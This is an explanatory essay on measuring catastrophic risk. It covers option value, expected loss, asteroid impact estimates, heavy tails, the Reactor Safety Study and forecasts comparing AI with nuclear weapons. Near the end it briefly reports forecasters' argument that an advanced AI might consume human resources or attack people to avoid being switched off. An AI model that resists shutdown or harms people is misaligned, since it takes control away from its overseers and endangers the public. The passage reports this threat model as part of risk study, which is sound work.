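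In 2002, Nick Bostrom named the broader idea *existential risk*, meaning a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. The second half of this definition covers disasters that kill nobody, such as a worldwide dictatorship that can never fall. A famine that killed 5 billion people would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would not be existential if the survivors eventually recovered. "Existential" describes how bad and how lasting the outcome would be, so a person can call something an existential risk and still think it extremely unlikely.

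Counting the future in this way distinguishes a war that kills 99% of people from one that kills everyone. It doesn't show which of two technologies is more dangerous if both could cause extinction, because the loss would be equally permanent.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Irreversibility also matters for disasters much smaller than extinction. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wild land when people may later learn that it was worth more untouched. They showed that an irreversible choice has a hidden disadvantage, because whoever makes it gives up the chance to act on what they learn afterward.

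A hypothetical technology illustrates the effect. Deploying it brings 10 units of benefit now and 10 later. But there is a 10% chance that it turns out to be dangerous, in which case it will do 200 units of harm later, instead of bringing the second 10 units of benefit, unless someone withdraws it. Everyone will know by then whether it is dangerous.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
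| Deploy, and withdraw it if it is dangerous | 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 19 |
| Wait, and deploy later if it is safe | 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Deploy with no way to withdraw | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 | −1 |

The technology and its chance of being dangerous are the same in every row. Being able to withdraw the technology is worth 20, which is enough to turn the worst of the three choices into the best.

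With a loss of 200, irreversible deployment is worse than never deploying, which is worth 0. With a loss of 150, irreversible deployment is worth 10 + 9 − 15, or 4, so an analyst who considered only whether to deploy now or never would go ahead. That would be a mistake, because waiting is worth 9. In this example the mistake is possible whenever the loss is between 100 and 190. Economists call the advantage of being able to decide later, with better information, *option value*.

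A company that promises to withdraw a dangerous product may fail to do so, so reversibility is usually a matter of degree. Suppose withdrawal fails with probability f. Deployment is then worth 19 − 20f, because a failure brings back the loss of 200 in the 10% of cases where the technology is dangerous. At f = 0.5 the value is 9, the same as waiting, so deploying first is worse than waiting if the recall works less than half the time.

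The calculation also assumes that people will learn about the danger while they wait. Sometimes they can, by testing in a laboratory or watching another country, but some dangers appear only when many people use a technology. If people learn nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble later, without the first 10. Deploying later is worth 9 − 20, or −11, so the best plan after waiting is never to deploy, and waiting is worth 0. In that situation, a small trial that its managers can shut down is usually better than either waiting or a full launch.

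The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that people who appeal to irreversibility tend to overlook the irreversible effects of refraining. Patients who die while a regulator studies a new drug cannot be saved by its later approval. A country that rejects nuclear power may build coal plants that run for 40 years, and much of their carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries. The objection applies to Navaie's view that the possibility of irreversible harm shifts the burden of proof onto people who call an AI system safe, because someone who expects AI to cure diseases could demand the same proof that delay is safe.

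The best reply is to measure the irreversible losses on both sides. Let D be the permanent loss from waiting, beyond the 10 that the table already leaves out. Waiting is then worth 9 − D, which is better than irreversible deployment, at −1, as long as D is less than 10. Sunstein accepts such weighing and thinks it can be worth giving something up to keep options open. Delay often causes the smaller permanent loss, because a government that waits a year can usually deploy the technology the year after and lose only one year's benefits. D could easily be more than 10 for a vaccine in the middle of an epidemic, but it would usually be much smaller for an AI model that its developer could offer online now and release for anyone to copy a year later.

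## Expected loss

An analyst calculates expected loss in the same way as the values of deploying and waiting. For the invented chemical plant, with its 9% yearly chance of a leak that kills 10 people and 1% chance of an explosion that kills 1,000, the sum is

0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.9 deaths a year

The explosion accounts for 10 of the 10.9 expected deaths a year. Eliminating the likelier accident would save an average of 0.9 lives a year, while halving the chance of an explosion would save 5.

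Expected loss is also the area under the exceedance curve. The plant's curve has a height of 0.10 up to 10 deaths and 0.01 from there to 1,000, so the area is 10 × 0.10 + 990 × 0.01, which is again 10.9. Expected loss therefore depends on the whole curve, whereas the worst case depends only on its right-hand end and a tail probability depends on only one point.

Expected losses can also be added together. Two such plants have an expected loss of 21.8 deaths a year, whether or not an accident at one makes an accident at the other more likely. Tail probabilities do depend on that connection, so the chance of at least one explosion is about 2% if the plants are independent but only 1% if they always explode together. A government can therefore add the expected losses from thousands of sources without knowing how the sources are connected.

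Insurers rely on expected loss to set premiums. Suppose each of 100,000 houses has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a fire that costs $200,000. The expected loss is $200 per house per year. If the fires are independent, there will usually be between 80 and 120 a year, so a premium of $200 plus expenses and a margin will normally cover the claims. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement Of Principles Ratemaking* (2021), the first principle is that a rate is "an estimate of the expected value of future costs".

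Government economists use expected values for a similar reason, since good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many regulations. Circular A-4, the White House's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of American regulations, asks agencies to report expected values when they can estimate probabilities. The 2003 version is current because the White House budget office withdrew a 2023 revision in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

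Good and bad luck can't average out in a disaster that happens only once, and many people give extra weight to deaths that happen all at once. *Evaluating Technological Risk* (Lathrop, 1981) describes a gas terminal proposed for Oxnard, California. Consultants judged it very safe, although their report included an extremely unlikely accident with up to 70,000 deaths. That scenario led California to require a remote site. Lathrop pointed out that such decisions may show that expected deaths are too narrow a measure, not that officials are irrational.

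It isn't clear which way to correct the measure, though. Lathrop also describes a result by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. Under certain consistency conditions, anyone who wants individual risks to be more equal must prefer a small chance of many deaths to a large chance of few, if the expected number is the same. People's worries in California implied the opposite preference. Expected loss treats the two risks as equal, which is a point in its favor as a default.

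### Asteroids and airliners

In a January 1994 paper in *Nature*, the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison calculated that an American's lifetime chance of dying in an asteroid or comet impact was about 1 in 20,000, the same as the chance of dying in a passenger plane crash (reported in Ball, *Beware bolts from the blue*, *The Independent*). The comparison is surprising because airliners crash every year, while there are hardly any credible records of a meteorite killing anyone.

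In *The Impact Hazard*, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) set out the calculation for asteroid impacts. They estimated from craters on the Moon and counts of known asteroids that an impact of at least 500,000 megatons happens about once in 500,000 years. An asteroid about 1.6 kilometers across would release that much energy. The dust would dim the sun and ruin harvests around the world, and they assumed that 1.5 billion people would die.

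1.5 billion deaths × 2 impacts per million years = 3,000 deaths a year

With about 5.5 billion people alive, each person's risk was about 1 in 2 million a year. Tsunamis from smaller impacts might add hundreds of deaths a year, and over a lifetime the total came to about 1 in 20,000. Most of it came from impacts just large enough to cause a global famine:

| Impact | Average deaths per impact | Frequency | Expected deaths a year |
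|---|---|---|---|
| Like the 1908 explosion over Tunguska, Siberia | 14,000 | every few centuries | tens |
| Just large enough for global famine | 1.5 billion | every 500,000 years | 3,000 |
| Like the one that killed the dinosaurs | 5 billion | every 100 million years | 50 |

Good evidence supported the frequency. The figure of 1.5 billion deaths depended partly on how the three had defined a global catastrophe, which was an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity. They were also unsure how large such an impact had to be, and their range for its energy spanned a factor of 100. The lifetime risk could therefore be anything from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

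*The Danger from Asteroid Impact*, by the astronomers who run the ATLAS sky survey, calls the comparison with plane crashes misleading because the average for asteroids comes from a billion deaths every few million years. The arithmetic is right, but a reader could easily think that the two causes kill similar numbers each decade. The chance of a famine-causing impact during a 70-year life is only about 1 in 7,000. The astronomer Alan Harris joked that an actuary would charge about the same premium for death by asteroid as for death by terrorism, but would pay out a little every year for terrorism and would not be around to pay for the asteroid.

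In 1998 NASA committed itself to finding 90% of the asteroids more than a kilometer across, a project known as the Spaceguard Survey. Astronomers can calculate where a known asteroid will go over the next century or so, and none of the large ones they found will hit Earth in that time. Estimates of the expected loss fell steadily, as Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, and the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) record:

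| Estimate | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues, 1993 | 3,000 |
| Chapman, 2004, ignoring which asteroids astronomers had found | 1,090 |
| Chapman, 2004, for when the survey was complete | 155 |
| National Research Council, 2010, with 85% of the large asteroids found | 91 |

The estimated risk first dropped because there turned out to be fewer large asteroids than astronomers had thought, and it seemed to take a bigger one to cause a global disaster. Most of the remaining drop came from checking the paths of individual asteroids. Harris later put the lifetime odds of dying from an impact at about 1 in 700,000, according to Discover's *Death by meteorite*. Morrison (2008), in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency*, reprinted an article in which Harris compared the remaining risk with that of dying in a fireworks accident.

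The survey lowered the expected loss without changing any asteroid's course. A survey does not remove the risk, and "one just learns more about that risk", as the National Research Council put it. If astronomers had found a large asteroid on its way to Earth, the survey would have raised the expected loss enormously. Expected loss depends on what the observer knows as well as on the object itself, so a safety test can also lower the expected loss from a technology without changing the technology.

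The expected loss from a smaller asteroid, 2024 YR4, fell within days. On February 18, 2025, NASA put its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, the highest it had ever given for an object that large. New observations cut the figure to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and within days to 0.004%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat to Earth* (2025). If an impact would have killed 10,000 people, the expected loss fell from 310 deaths to 0.4. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that observations in February 2026 ruled out an impact for at least a century.

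The probability had risen before it fell. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained that as astronomers narrowed down the region where the asteroid could be, Earth, while still inside that region, filled a growing share of it. These changes don't mean that the 3.1% was a mistake, since about 97 in 100 asteroids correctly given a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth will miss.

### Heavy tails

Asteroid sizes roughly follow a power law, under which larger objects become rarer only gradually. Losses with this pattern have a *heavy tail*, and their average can depend mostly on events that nobody has seen. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is 1, the chance of a loss greater than x is

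P(X > x) = x^(−α)

The tail is heavier when the exponent α is smaller. The median, which half of all losses exceed, is 2^(1/α). The mean is α ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

| Exponent α | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | 21 |
| 1 | 2 | infinite |

A statistician with a modest amount of data could easily mistake an exponent of 1.05 for 1.2. Typical losses are almost the same for both exponents, but the expected loss is more than three times as high at 1.05.

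With an exponent of 1.1, the largest 1% of losses account for about two thirds of the mean. A record of 100 losses has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and its average will then be around 3.8 instead of the true mean of 11. The largest one in a million losses account for more than a quarter of the mean, so even a long record of moderate losses doesn't guarantee that the true mean is moderate.

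The number of people alive limits how many of them can die, so the expected number of deaths among them is finite. But with a very heavy tail, the expected number depends largely on that limit. If the exponent is 0.5 and no loss can exceed 8 million, the mean is about 5,700. Raising the limit to 8 billion raises the mean to about 179,000, even though ordinary losses stay the same.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to the most advanced AI. Their starting model, borrowed from insurance, defines the expected loss in a year as the average number of harmful events multiplied by the average loss per event. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies on the first group alone infers future risks only from past ones, which they call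 the Lucretius problem. Nobody can put a probability on a catastrophe in the third group.

Their remedy is to have one team repeatedly write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, so that catastrophes move from the third group into the second. They take the idea partly from an American program that asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. This is a good way to estimate the damage rigorously, but it assumes the attack happens, and for AI the probability is probably harder to estimate than the damage.

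### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a heavy tail could make the expected loss from climate change infinite. He called this the dismal theorem.

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often assume that its value quadruples when a person's consumption halves. On this assumption, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of today's consumption, and its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

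The other is about learning from limited data. If scientists knew exactly how variable the climate's response to carbon dioxide is, they could use a bell curve, on which the probability of more extreme outcomes quickly becomes negligible. But they have to estimate that variability from a limited record, and allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate turns the bell curve into a distribution with a heavy tail.

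Some invented numbers show what happens when the value of a dollar rises faster than the probabilities fall:

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |

Each row is less likely than the one above it but adds ten times as much to the sum, so the sum has no limit. Taken literally, this result means that society should give up almost everything today for one extra dollar that is guaranteed to be there in the future even in the worst cases. If each row were 1,000 times less likely than the one above it, the entries in the final column would shrink from row to row and the sum would be finite.

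The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied the same year that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be heavy enough, and the value of a dollar has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay almost any amount to remove even the tiniest chance of total ruin. If they would, governments would have spent far more on preventing asteroid strikes. Nordhaus also thought that governments could learn and change course before the worst happened. In runs of a climate-economy model, catastrophe required a very sensitive climate, steeply rising damage and a long failure to act.

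Weitzman never meant the infinity literally, and accepted that some limit on the value of avoiding ruin would make the sum finite. But the answer would then depend heavily on the limit chosen, about which there is little evidence. Nordhaus seems right that the theorem cannot justify unlimited spending on a danger. Weitzman's warning still holds for any finite estimate in which most of the total comes from the far tail, because two analysts with the same data can choose different tails and get very different totals.

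### Counting future generations

A similar problem arises if the sum includes people who have not been born. The earlier example of humanity's future included 10 trillion such people. Consider a technology with a 1 in 1 billion chance each year of causing extinction. Its expected loss is 8 deaths a year if only living people count, but about 10,000 if future people count too. Counting future people would therefore rank it as more dangerous than a technology that is certain to kill 1,000 people every year.

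When more future lives are at stake, even smaller probabilities of extinction can dominate a comparison of expected losses. In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom used a figure of 10¹⁶ future lives to calculate that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. People who don't consider never being born a loss can reject the premise. Others accept that future people matter but still distrust the conclusion.

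Philosophers use the word *fanaticism* for a willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger promises the mathematician Pascal a fantastic reward the next day in exchange for his wallet. Pascal is almost sure the promise is false, but the mugger can keep raising the offer until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people think something is wrong with a rule that lets Pascal be robbed this way.

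The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have examined a chain of choices like the following. A 99% chance of a harm seems worse than the certainty of a harm one-tenth as great. Multiplying the probability by 0.99 and the harm by ten again seems to make things worse again. After 2,000 steps, the chance is less than 1 in 500 million, but if every step made things worse, this remote chance is worse than the original certain harm. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say either that at some step a 1% cut in probability outweighed a tenfold increase in harm, or that the last option can be no worse than the first even though every step made things worse.

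A common way to keep tiny probabilities of enormous harm from dominating a comparison is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But an analyst can then make a risk disappear by splitting it into many accidents, each with a probability below the threshold. Another way is to cap how bad any outcome can be. Neither is fully satisfying, but the dispute matters less than it may seem, because many real comparisons don't depend on tiny probabilities. Some forecasters, for example, give AI a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. In a population of 8 billion, that amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations.

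The more practical objection is that people make the probabilities up. Few people could tell from any evidence whether a technology's yearly chance of causing extinction is 1 in a billion or 1 in a trillion. If extinction would mean the loss of 10 trillion future lives, the first gives an expected loss of 10,000 lives a year and the second gives 10. A critic can also invent a tiny chance that the same technology will prevent extinction, and then the sign of the expected loss depends on which guess is larger.

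Defenders of expected loss rightly reply that leaving out an uncertain danger amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. Asteroids show that a small probability can be well supported. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated the orbits of 5 million objects for 150 years and found three that hit Earth. From this they estimated that an asteroid at least 140 meters across hits about once in 11,000 years. One simulated hit more or fewer would have changed the yearly probability by about a third. Their figure is about twice that of two other recent studies, which is close agreement for so rare an event. Extinction from a new technology has no past cases to count, so the honest course is to give a range of probabilities and report whether the ranking of technologies changes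 within it.

### Changing one small probability

Suppose an established technology kills 5,000 people every year. A new one kills 100 a year in ordinary accidents and has a small yearly chance, p, of a catastrophe that kills 1 billion. Its expected loss is 100 + p × 1 billion deaths a year.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year from the new technology | Share from the catastrophe | More dangerous |
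|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 200 | 50% | established |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,100 | 91% | established |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,100 | 99% | new |

If p rises tenfold, from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000, the new technology goes from less than a quarter as dangerous as the old one to twice as dangerous. If the ordinary accidents became ten times as common instead, expected deaths would rise only from 1,100 to 2,000, and the old technology would still be more dangerous.

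If one scenario contributes a share s of the expected loss, making it ten times as likely multiplies the total by 1 + 9s, and making it a tenth as likely multiplies the total by 1 − 0.9s. With a share of 91%, the first change makes the total about nine times as large, and the second reduces it by more than four fifths.

The same check works on a claim in a newspaper or a speech. When a claim gives an average number of deaths a year for something that has never killed anyone, it is worth asking what the largest term in the sum is. If removing that term changes the ranking, the next question is where its probability came from. A count of past events, a tested physical model or several independent estimates that roughly agree would each give it some support. A single round number with no range and no stated method gives it very little, even if the rest of the calculation is careful. Precise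 figures elsewhere in the sum can hide this weakness, because a total of 1,100 looks like a measurement even though 1,000 of it may be a guess.

The consequence also needs checking, as the 1.5 billion deaths in the asteroid calculation did, and so does whether both probabilities describe the same kind of event. Nugent and colleagues report that a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth than lightning is to strike a given person. They explain that this compares an impact anywhere on the planet with an accident to one individual. Without that explanation, the comparison would make the asteroid sound far deadlier to each of us than it is.

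When nobody can defend an exact probability, it often helps to work out the probability at which the ranking would change. The two invented technologies are equally dangerous when 100 + p × 1 billion = 5,000, so p is about 1 in 204,000. People who can't agree on p may still agree that it is well above or well below that figure. If they can't agree on that either, they don't know which technology has the higher expected loss.

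## The chance of exceeding a given level of harm

People who can't agree whether a catastrophe would kill 1 billion people or 5 billion may still agree on the chance that it would kill more than 100 million. That chance is a tail probability, P(X > *t*), where X is the number of deaths and the threshold *t* is 100 million. People who use this measure still have to defend a probability, but they don't have to multiply it by a disputed death toll.

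A good threshold marks a point at which the harm changes in kind. If a region's hospitals can treat 5,000 injured people at once, an accident that injures 6,000 is much worse than one that injures 4,000, because some of the injured will get no treatment. Insurers often start with a probability instead of a threshold. European Union rules require an insurer to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200, so its actuaries estimate the loss that has a 1 in 200 chance of being exceeded in a given year.

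Raising the threshold from 100,000 deaths to 10 million reversed the danger ranking of the hypothetical technologies B and C. Someone who picks the threshold after seeing the curves can often get the ranking they want, so a ranking deserves more trust if it stays the same when the threshold is several times higher or lower.

### From Farmer's line to the Reactor Safety Study

In 1967, F. R. Farmer proposed judging reactors by a limit on the chance of an accident that became stricter as the size of the release increased. He drew a graph with the amount of radioactive iodine an accident would release along the bottom and the accident's yearly chance up the side. Engineers could plot each possible accident as a point, and if the point lay above a sloping line, the accident was too likely for its size. Under this limit, a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times less likely.

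Farmer's graph treats accidents one at a time, so it doesn't show when many kinds of accident just below the line add up to a large risk. An exceedance curve would show the combined risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) contained such curves for 100 American reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

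Rasmussen's team could not estimate the chance of a disaster by counting past ones, because American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years and none had melted. Instead, they calculated it from the chances of smaller failures. They began with a mishap such as a broken cooling pipe and drew an *event tree*, which branches at each safety system according to whether it works. To find the chance that a system fails, they drew a *fault tree*, which traces the failure back to pumps, valves and human mistakes for which there are records. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of the whole sequence. If a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, the chance of the core melting this way is 1 in a million a year.

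The team then estimated how much radioactive material each sequence would release, and combined these estimates with different weather conditions and downwind populations. This gave a long list of death tolls, each with a probability, from which they drew the exceedance curve. For hazards such as air crashes and fires, the team could rely largely on records of past events.

Some of the results, from the study's main report, show how the curves compare at two thresholds:

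| Cause | Yearly chance of at least 100 deaths | Yearly chance of at least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crashes | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Releases of toxic gas | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Earthquakes | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
| Meteorites | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Air crashes are 50 times as likely as toxic gas to kill at least 100 people, but only half as likely to kill at least 1,000. Reactors are as likely as meteorites to reach each threshold. The study's executive summary said that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. It put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a motor accident. It said the probabilities for reactors might be off by a factor of about 5 in either direction, and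 the death tolls by a factor of about 4.

The curves covered only people who would die soon after an accident. Rasmussen's team said they left out later deaths because nobody had figures for the long-term effects of other kinds of accident. But dam failures and air crashes cause few delayed deaths, while radiation causes cancer for decades. In the worst accident the study tabulated, about 3,300 people would die quickly and about 45,000 would die later from cancer. Leaving out the later deaths applied the same rule to every kind of accident, but it heavily favored reactors.

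### What the Lewis review found

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven outside experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its margins of error were "greatly understated" but could not say by how much.

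A single cause can disable several safety systems. Suppose a reactor has two pumps and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that would destroy both, the chance of losing both is about 100 times higher. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled many safety systems at once.

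The same fire also showed why the estimates might be too high. The operators at Browns Ferry kept the fuel cool by improvising, and Rasmussen's team had no way to quantify that ability. Lewis and colleagues saw no way to weigh the errors that made the estimates too high against those that made them too low. They also found thin data, statistical methods that were sometimes wrong, and calculations so hard to follow that other experts could not check them properly. They doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

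The study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Operating experience did little to support this figure, because by the rule of three, 200 reactor-years without a melt rule out only a chance above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The evidence that the chance was lower than that came entirely from event trees and fault trees. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that such methods could give much confidence that it was far below 1 in 67. The other reviewers considered the methods sound and wanted the Commission to use them more.

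In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis stressed that the review had found no reason to think the risk itself was understated. Even if the chance of a deadly reactor accident were 100 times the study's estimate, other accidents would still be about 100 times as likely to kill large numbers of people quickly, instead of 10,000 times. But reactor accidents would no longer be tied with meteorites. Neither comparison is much help in judging the risk of cancer.

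In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, which Lewis and colleagues had called a poor description of the study. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The study had attributed a large part of the danger to small leaks and human errors, and Wellock credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation. Accidents have since destroyed the cores of one reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That makes five damaged cores in about 20,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 4,000, which is five times the study's estimate, although Rasmussen's team never examined Chernobyl's reactor design. At Fukushima one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors, the kind of shared failure that had worried the reviewers.

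### Drawing a line between tolerable and intolerable

Regulators of chemical plants, dams and railways have turned Farmer's idea into a formula. Let F(N) be the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. A plant passes if, for every N,

F(N) ≤ C/Nᵃ

The constant C sets how strict the rule is overall, and the exponent *a* sets how much stricter it becomes for larger accidents. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −*a*. With C at 0.001, the limits are:

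| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency if *a* = 1 | Highest yearly frequency if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

With *a* = 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. If a plant's risk falls exactly on this line, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people contribute as much to its expected deaths as accidents that kill 100 to 1,000, which is why people call the line risk-neutral. With *a* = 2, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare, which reflects a strong aversion to large disasters. Dutch officials have used *a* = 2 for hazardous plants, with the same C as in the table, while British officials have generally preferred *a* = 1.

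In a 1997 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued that such lines lead to incoherent decisions. An invented choice between two plants illustrates the problem, using the limits for *a* = 1. One plant has a yearly chance of 1.5 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 10 people. The other has a yearly chance of 1.5 in 100,000 of an accident that kills 100. Both fail the test. If officials toss a coin to decide which to build, the yearly chance before the toss is 0.825 in 10,000 for at least 10 deaths and 0.75 in 100,000 for at least 100, so the coin toss passes. Officials who apply the test would therefore accept the coin toss but reject both of the plants it could select.

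The fault comes from judging a whole curve by its worst point relative to the line. A plant can also fail because its curve rises slightly above the line at 10 deaths, while another with several times as many expected deaths passes because its curve stays just below the line everywhere. Evans and Verlander recommended scoring each accident by how bad it is, multiplying each score by the accident's probability, and adding up the results. The scores can rise as steeply with the number of deaths as needed to reflect people's dislike of large disasters. A coin toss between the two plants then gets the average of their totals, so it can never be better than both.

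Their objection is correct, and it is a good reason not to use a line to decide close cases. A line is still an easy way to find the plants that need a closer look. It is much less useful for comparing whole technologies, because a limit on the risk from one plant does not limit the combined risk from a thousand plants in one country.

### How bad it gets beyond the threshold

Tail probability has a blind spot. With a threshold of 100,000 deaths, it counts C's extinction and B's million deaths as the same kind of event. *Expected shortfall* repairs this by giving the average loss in the cases where harm exceeds the threshold:

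E(X | X > *t*) = (sum of pᵢxᵢ for all xᵢ above *t*) ÷ P(X > *t*)

The expected shortfall is 1 million deaths for B and 8 billion for C. Multiplying it by the tail probability gives the part of expected loss that comes from the tail, which for B and C is the entire expected loss.

Expected shortfall needs to appear alongside the tail probability, because on its own it can make a safer technology look more dangerous. Suppose a technology has a yearly chance of 9 in 10,000 of killing 200,000 people and a chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing 2 million. Above a threshold of 100,000 deaths, its expected shortfall is 380,000. If engineers eliminate the smaller disaster, the expected shortfall rises to 2 million, because only the larger disaster is left in the average. Yet the technology has become safer, and its tail probability has fallen by nine tenths.

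Banks avoid this problem by fixing the probability instead of the loss. Under international rules agreed in 2016, they average their losses over the worst 2.5% of cases. Averaging deaths over the worst 1 in 1,000 years would give 380,000 for the technology before the improvement and 200,000 after it. Heavy tails are still a problem for both approaches.

### AI and nuclear weapons at two thresholds

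The clearest rank reversal between AI and nuclear weapons comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two) and 80 experts in various fields. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them, with prizes for persuasive arguments.

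The organizers asked about two thresholds. A *catastrophe* meant that more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, died within five years. *Extinction* meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The medians for AI come from an account by Hadshar, and those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute:

| | Superforecasters: AI | Superforecasters: nuclear | AI experts: AI | Nuclear experts: nuclear |
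|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 3% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by then. The same people, answering at the same time, therefore ranked the two technologies differently depending on the level of harm.

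Raising the threshold did not change the order of the experts' forecasts for 2100, which put AI ahead of nuclear weapons at both levels of harm. The order did change with the date, as the experts' forecasts made nuclear weapons the more likely cause of a catastrophe by 2030 and AI the more likely cause by 2050. But 30 AI experts judged AI and 13 other people judged nuclear weapons, so the comparison includes differences between the groups as well as between the technologies. All 88 superforecasters who gave these forecasts judged both technologies.

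By both groups' figures, a catastrophe caused by AI would be more likely to end in human extinction than one caused by nuclear weapons. Dividing the superforecasters' chance of extinction by their chance of catastrophe gives about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons. The experts' figures give 25% and 7%. These are ratios of medians, so they are only a rough guide to what any one person believed. Participants noted that a nuclear war would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest and spare many remote islands, and they disagreed about whether nuclear winter would kill the survivors. Some argued that an advanced AI system might use up resources that humans need, or attack people to stop them from switching it off. Skeptics answered that hunting down millions of people in remote places would be difficult and that an AI system would have little reason to do it.

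How the superforecasters would divide money also depended on the question. They gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing such disasters. When the organizers asked them after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing yet, they gave the most to nuclear risk. A person can consistently give both answers if they think that nuclear risk deserves more spending in total but that AI risk is currently more underfunded.

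### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The organizers could not check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so on the long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The 16 superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters and barely above the 0.074% that superforecasters as a whole gave for nuclear weapons. Skill at predicting other people's answers may go with good judgment, but it may also come from belonging to a small group whose members talk to each other a lot.

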